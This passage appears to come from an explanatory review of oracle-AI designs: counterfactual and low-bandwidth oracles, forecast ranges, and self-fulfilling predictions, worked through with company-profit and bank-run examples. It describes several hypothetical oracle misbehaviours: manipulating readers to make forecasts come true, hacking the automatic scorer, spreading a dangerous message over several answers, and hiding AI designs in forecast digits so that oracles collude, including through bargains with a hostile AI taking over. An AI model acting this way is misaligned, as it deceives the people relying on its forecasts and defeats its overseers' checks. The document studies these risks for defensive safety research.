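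In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an oracle that accounts for how readers will react to its answers but has no reason to steer them. They would train a predictor on fixed data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. It could then forecast the result of publishing each possible answer, for example that publishing a profit forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8. If several answers would come true once published, separate software would choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. If none would, the software could choose the one that comes closest. The argument is theoretical, and part of it assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce.

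Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases like the company experiment, the range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach. For company 20, this is 6 to 10.5. If the public acts on any forecast in that range, the profit falls between 7.8 and 10.5, which is still within the range. But a range can be too wide to be useful. One version of the rule, which includes every self-fulfilling answer, would give the founder a range of 10 to 90 percent for her chance of success.

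### Limiting the oracle to a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer, but the oracle has to choose it from a short list that its developers believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. To allow more general answers, developers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers. The oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

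In one example, the oracle predicts which of 26 companies' shares will do best over the next week. It receives 1 if its choice comes first, 0.96 if second, and 0 if last.

If the question is about a settled outcome, this oracle has no incentive to steer it and learns from every answer, like an ordinary predictor. The list also helps protect against answers that manipulate readers in other ways, but limits detail, since a choice among 26 names carries less than 5 bits of information.

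If people read the answer first, the oracle can still steer the outcome by choosing which name to give. Suppose it has to name the company with the highest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30 percent. Company 1 would earn 25 without being named. Company 6 would earn 20, but naming it raises this to 26, the highest profit. Any company from 1 to 6 would likewise have the highest profit if named, so the oracle gets full reward for naming any of them, and the reward doesn't determine which one it picks.

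Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. With a boost of 4 percent instead of 30, the question about profits would qualify, because only company 1 would come first when named. For such questions, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one. The worst questions are ones whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely. If the question is which bank will fail next, a list of 26 names could be enough to start a bank run.

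| Design | Outcome settled before the answer appears | People read the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | No incentive to steer; learns from every case | Can gain by steering the outcome with any answer it likes |
| Counterfactual oracle | No incentive to steer; learns only from erasures | No incentive to steer; predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | No incentive to steer; learns from every case but gives little detail | Can gain by steering, but only with answers on the list |

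So an ordinary predictor is the best of the three for settled outcomes, unless its readers need protection from the text of the answer. For open outcomes, the counterfactual oracle has the safest incentives. The low-bandwidth oracle is useful when people have to act on the answer to find out whether it was good.

One such case is choosing a research project to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle names along with another picked at random, and rewarding the oracle by how much better its choice turns out. People can judge this as subjectively as they like. This reward is a form of hindsight feedback, so it has the same weakness as the earlier cases. The oracle gains by naming a project that will look successful, whether or not it succeeds.

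Using several low-bandwidth oracles to get longer answers can undo the protection. Suppose developers consider messages of up to 5 bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can only check the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain when people read the whole.

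## Oracles whose hidden answers still have effects

A counterfactual oracle has no reason to influence people as long as erasing its answer really leaves the world without that answer. In practice, an erased answer can still have effects. Staff may ask again, a competitor's oracle may answer the same question, or the answer may interfere with the program that scores it. People may also react to not getting an answer. Some of these effects give the oracle a reason to manipulate people, while others only change what it honestly predicts.

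### Asking again after an erasure

When an oracle's answer is erased, people still want an answer and are tempted to ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. Users want to know what would happen if they read neither answer, which is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1, E_2]$. But the first oracle earns its reward whenever its answer stays hidden, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1]$. In most of those cases, people have read the second oracle's answer.

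Company 20 from the 26-company experiment shows how much this matters. It earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast and $4.2 + 0.6\,o$ if people read a forecast of $o$. Suppose each answer has a 1 percent chance of erasure, and that staff turn to a second oracle after an erasure but never to a third. The second oracle predicts 6. People usually read this, and the company then earns 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer is

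$$0.01 \times 6 + 0.99 \times 7.8 \approx 7.78$$

With a third oracle in reserve, the first one's answer rises to 8.86, and with a fourth to 9.51.

In *underspecification of oracle ai*, Rubi and Johannes expect users to ask the same oracle the same question again, perhaps in different words. If they keep asking until they see an answer, someone always ends up reading a forecast, and the oracle learns to predict the self-fulfilling 10.5. Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden forecast. For example, a published forecast of a supplier's sales may give away the hidden forecast of the company's profit. Armstrong and O'Rourke let developers hide the answers to several related questions under one erasure and add up the scores, but the developers would still have to recognize which questions are related.

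### Two oracles with separate erasures

The same thing can happen without anyone asking twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's prediction assumes that nobody will see its own answer but that people will see the other oracle's.

Suppose two oracles forecast company 20's profit, each with its own 1 percent chance of erasure, and readers act on whichever answer they see. If both oracles give the same answer $x$, then

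$$x = 0.01(6) + 0.99(4.2 + 0.6x)$$

so $x = 4.218/0.406$, or about 10.4. A lone oracle would have said 6.

The forecast rises because each oracle takes the other's forecast into account, though neither is trying to manipulate anyone. Each honestly estimates the profit in cases where its own answer stays hidden, and in those cases its answer cannot affect the profit. If both start at 6 and developers keep retraining them, their answers climb through 7.78, 8.84 and 9.47. The published forecast becomes more accurate, since announcing 10.4 leads to a profit of about 10.4, but it no longer describes what would happen without a forecast.

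If one random draw always hides both answers together, $x$ returns to 6. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests this remedy, since it traces the problem to developers who don't coordinate their random numbers. More generally, let $q$ be the chance that people read another oracle's answer when an erasure hides the first one's. Then

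$$x = \frac{6 - 1.8q}{1 - 0.6q}$$

| Arrangement | $q$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One draw hides both answers | 0 | 6 |
| Two oracles, separate 50% chances of erasure | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| Two oracles, separate 10% chances | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Two oracles, separate 1% chances | 0.99 | 10.4 |
| Three oracles, separate 1% chances | 0.9999 | 10.5 |

Frequent erasures are therefore a poor substitute for a shared draw, since the forecast is still 7.3 even when half of all answers are hidden. A shared draw takes little effort, but competitors have to agree on it, and a single oracle outside the agreement brings the problem back. Other designs for safe predictors also leave this case open. Bengio and colleagues, for example, state their safety guarantee for a single predictor and leave interactions between several to future work.

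### People who react to the silence

An erasure can itself change what people do. Suppose investors expect a forecast and take its absence as bad news, so that company 20 earns 4 after an erasure instead of 6. The oracle then learns to predict 4. If people respond to a published forecast as before, the company earns $4.2 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.6$, and the forecast is too low by 2.6 instead of 1.8. The forecast is less accurate, but the oracle still gains nothing by alarming investors, because a random draw decides when its forecast is erased. Heitzig's proposal to report a range has a similar weakness, because the range starts from the outcome when the oracle refuses to answer, so here it would run from 4 to 10.5.

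Developers can't avoid such reactions just by moving the erasure into the oracle's planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes simulations of a related agent, which plans as if the terminal people use to correct it did not work. The people in its imagined world physically attack the agent because they have no working terminal, and this has strange effects on what the agent does in the real world.

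An oracle could instead plan as if it didn't exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that imagined world would still want an answer, so the oracle would predict that they build another oracle and ask it. That oracle would reason the same way, and the chain could end in a self-fulfilling answer. Imagining a world where oracles are impossible would break the chain, but nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this, and such a world may be too unlike the real one to be informative. Rubi and Johannes also suggest stopping the chain by imagining a simple substitute that gives fixed answers. If the substitute always answered 6 for company 20, the oracle would predict 7.8.

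### A scorer within the oracle's reach

Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. In the discussion of the *Counterfactual Oracles* post, AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so the oracle's answer could affect it. If developers merely make the machine hard to hack, they are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. The post's author replied that the scorer can be a very simple machine that stores the answer in memory and measures its distance from the recorded outcome. This seems much less risky than letting people read the answer before scoring it.

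If an answer can corrupt the scorer even when it is hidden from people, a counterfactual oracle and an ordinary predictor both gain by corrupting the scorer, so the counterfactual oracle is no safer in that respect. It still has no reason to manipulate its readers. But the draw that decides whether an answer is hidden comes after the oracle writes it, so people will usually see answers written to attack the scorer. They may notice that something is wrong, or the text may harm them.

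### Oracles that cooperate

In the calculation for company 20, each oracle took the other's answer as given. More sophisticated oracles might work together. Suppose each could hide, in the last digits of its forecast, the design for an AI system that would reward the other oracle. When an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people usually read the second one's, build the system, and the system gives the first oracle full marks. If an honest forecast earns 0.9 out of 1 after an erasure, cooperation earns about

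$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.999$$

Each oracle's design helps only the other oracle, so a causal oracle, which considers only the effects of its own answer, has no reason to include a design. But an oracle might treat its choice as evidence about what similar systems will choose, and conclude that if it includes a design, the other one will too. Rubi and Johannes call such oracles "acausal" and consider them more dangerous. They hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but ordinary training data can't distinguish the two kinds. Even a causal oracle might cooperate if the other oracle can predict its answer and will include a design only if it predicts that the first will too.

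One proposed defense is an oracle that first assumes that it and every system that reasons like it will give a fixed harmless answer. It then predicts how everyone else would respond before choosing its real answer. This oracle would refuse all bargains of this kind, but would sometimes misjudge what the others do. A shared erasure is simpler, because nobody then reads either design in the cases that count for reward.

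A shared erasure wouldn't prevent a bargain between an oracle and a hostile AI system that is going to take over before the profit figure comes in. After an erasure, that system could set the figure to match the oracle's forecast, on condition that the forecast would have brought the system to power sooner if people had read it. The hostile system would have to be willing to reward the oracle after an erasure for help it would have received only without one. With a single oracle, such a bargain could only speed up a takeover that was coming anyway, and short-term forecasts would leave the system little time to act. All of these bargains come from thought experiments, not from trained systems.

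### What training rewards and what a predictor does

A common reply to worries about self-fulfilling forecasts is that developers only need to assign credit carefully. If nobody sees a training forecast until its outcome is known, training never rewards the forecast for changing the outcome. Everitt and colleagues also expect a system trained this way to keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even when people start to use them. Skeptics respond that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out that some answers come true because people believe them, even if it was never rewarded for such an answer. Others find this far-fetched and worry more about AI agents.

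*Joint Scoring Rules* lists several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without such a reward. It may search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or it may have learned only from historical data and generalize badly once its answers matter. Competition between models could also favor those that exploit their influence. The discussion of the *Counterfactual Oracles* post gives an example of such selection. Suppose developers scramble an oracle's parameters only when it gets a question wrong. They look only at the current question, but the oracles that last longest will be those that make their future questions easy. A counterfactual oracle could do this through its published answers, which affect what people ask next. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, has no obvious mechanism of this kind.

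Rubi and Johannes see some reason for optimism, because honest reporting is simpler than maximizing a score. Both require the oracle to estimate probabilities, but maximizing the score takes an additional calculation that doesn't help in training. If forecasts of 80 percent and 30 percent would each prove accurate if given, an oracle that maximizes its score would give 80 percent, because the outcome is then more certain, while an honest oracle could give either.

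*Joint Scoring Rules* reports a less encouraging result for developers who want to convert an existing predictor. The experiment used a toy environment and started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the incentive to manipulate reduced the manipulation more slowly and less completely than training the models in a zero-sum competition. In that competition, each model's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Making the world more predictable raises every model's accuracy equally, so it improves no model's score. The models forecast the result of each action people might take, and people can read every forecast.

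Developers could also test a trained predictor directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes telling a model that people will do whatever it predicts, and asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A bias toward simple experiments would suggest that the model is favoring a future that is easy to predict. The developers then repeat the question but tell the model that people will ignore its answer. If the bias disappears, the model's expectation that its answer would influence people probably caused it.

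### Comparison with an ordinary predictor

With separate erasures, the two oracles forecasting company 20's profit end up close to an ordinary predictor, at 10.4 compared with 10.5. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle among many others is "indistinguishable" from an ordinary one. But company 20 has only one self-fulfilling profit, and counterfactual and ordinary oracles can still differ when there are several.

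*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If readers see a forecast of $p$, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all come true. Suppose the chance without a forecast would be either 50 or 70 percent, and the penalty is the squared error. Suppose also that two newspapers repeatedly retrain their counterfactual oracles, starting from that chance.

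| Predictor | Forecast and resulting chance of a run, if 50% unread | Forecast and resulting chance of a run, if 70% unread |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual oracle | 50%, then 48% | 70%, then 72% |
| Two, with separate 1% chances of erasure | 11%, then 10% | 89%, then 90% |
| Ordinary predictor that maximizes its score | 100%, then 95% | 100%, then 95% |

The ordinary predictor forecasts a bank run with certainty in both cases because this makes the outcome most predictable. Its average penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 or 90 percent. The pair of oracles has no such incentive and only amplifies whichever outcome was already more likely. This is enough to raise a 70 percent risk to 90 percent, so the pair loses much of a single oracle's advantage but still does better than the score-maximizer.

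The pair does only as well as an ordinary predictor that never plans around its influence and that developers retrain after each published forecast. Starting from the same forecasts, that predictor also drifts to 10 or 90 percent. The two kinds also do almost equally well in a large crowd of predictors. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions* shows that when each trader in a prediction market has little influence, forecasts end up close to self-fulfilling ones, so an ordinary predictor can do little to steer outcomes there.

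None of these arguments shows that a counterfactual oracle would manipulate people more than an ordinary predictor would in its place. But the oracle can be less accurate, as with company 20, and slower to learn. The *Counterfactual Oracles* post warns that an oracle may perform very badly, perhaps harmfully, while it adjusts to new conditions. If it learns from only one answer in a hundred, people may read many bad answers before it has adjusted.
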